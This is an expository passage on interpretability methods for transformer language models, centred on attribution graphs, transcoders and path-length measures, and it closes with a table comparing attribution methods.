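With ten labelled examples, the method averaged 75.0% across six classification tasks and four models, against 71.2% for the best of three standard fine-tuning methods. With 100 examples, the advantage disappeared. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 512 heads, changing a single head improved phishing-link detection by about two points. Oikarinen and colleagues did not compare their method with reweighting direct contributions, so it is unclear how much the indirect paths add.

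### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs make it possible to sum over paths in models with MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using millions of features, only a few of which are active at each token. For a given prompt, it freezes the attention patterns and normalization divisors, and adds error terms so that the output matches the original model's exactly. Each feature still has an activation threshold, but the connections between features are linear.

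If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, its connection to a later feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t} ,$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is a sum over every route from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and skip connections. With six attention layers between the features and two heads in each, a connection at one token position could include up to 729 head sequences. The graph shows them as a single arrow, so its path lengths count steps between features and not heads.

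To measure path length, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled connections. Suppose the output receives 3 directly from the input and 1 from a feature whose only connection is from the input. The direct path has a strength of 0.75 and the two-step path a strength of 0.25, so the average length, weighted by strength, is 1.25. If two features in a row replace that feature and pass on the same value, the average rises to 1.5, although the output hasn't changed.

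A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP at a time, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder can write to all later layers. Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 3.7 for the per-layer version and 2.3 for the cross-layer version, with 10 million features each. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph merged them into features in the first layer.

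The language model was the same in both cases, so the difference in length comes from the choice of units. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another in turn. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

The choice of unit also affects direct contributions. When *Through the Looking Glass* counted whole attention heads instead of the 64 channels in each one, attention's apparent share of the predictions rose by two thirds.

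This measure also differs from the sums $M(L,k)$ because it uses absolute values. Connections of +5 and −5 cancel in an ordinary sum, but each counts fully towards average path length. Long paths in a graph can therefore have a lot of influence by this measure even when their total effect on the output is zero.

Experiments on the original model partly support the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. A feature's influence through all paths also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct connection alone, which suggests that the intermediate steps are real. But the graph's predictions became much less accurate over many layers.

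Like path isolation, attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended where it did. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because that step determined where the model attended. Kamath and colleagues later developed their method for splitting attention scores to fill this gap. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have collaborated to replicate and extend attribution graphs.

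### The methods side by side

The table describes what each method does in an attention-only network, except for attribution graphs, which also need features in place of the MLPs.

| Method | Paths included | Attention | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path isolation | One path or a chosen set | Frozen or recomputed | Is this path enough for a correct answer? |
| Path deletion | All except one path | Usually frozen | Does the network need this path? |
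| Direct logit attribution | All that end with a given head | Frozen | How much does this head itself add to the score? |
| Attention rollout | All, with a fixed total weight for each length | Frozen and averaged over heads | Which positions could the information come from? |
| Gradient attribution | All through a given head | Frozen, or approximated near the normal run | How sensitive is the score to this head's output? |
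| Edge attribution patching | All through a given connection | Frozen or approximated | Roughly what would replacing this connection's signal do? |
| Single-component accuracy | All that end with a given head | Frozen | Does this head's direct contribution favour the right label? |
| Attribution graph | All between two features, as one connection | Frozen | Which features led to the answer, given where the model attended? |
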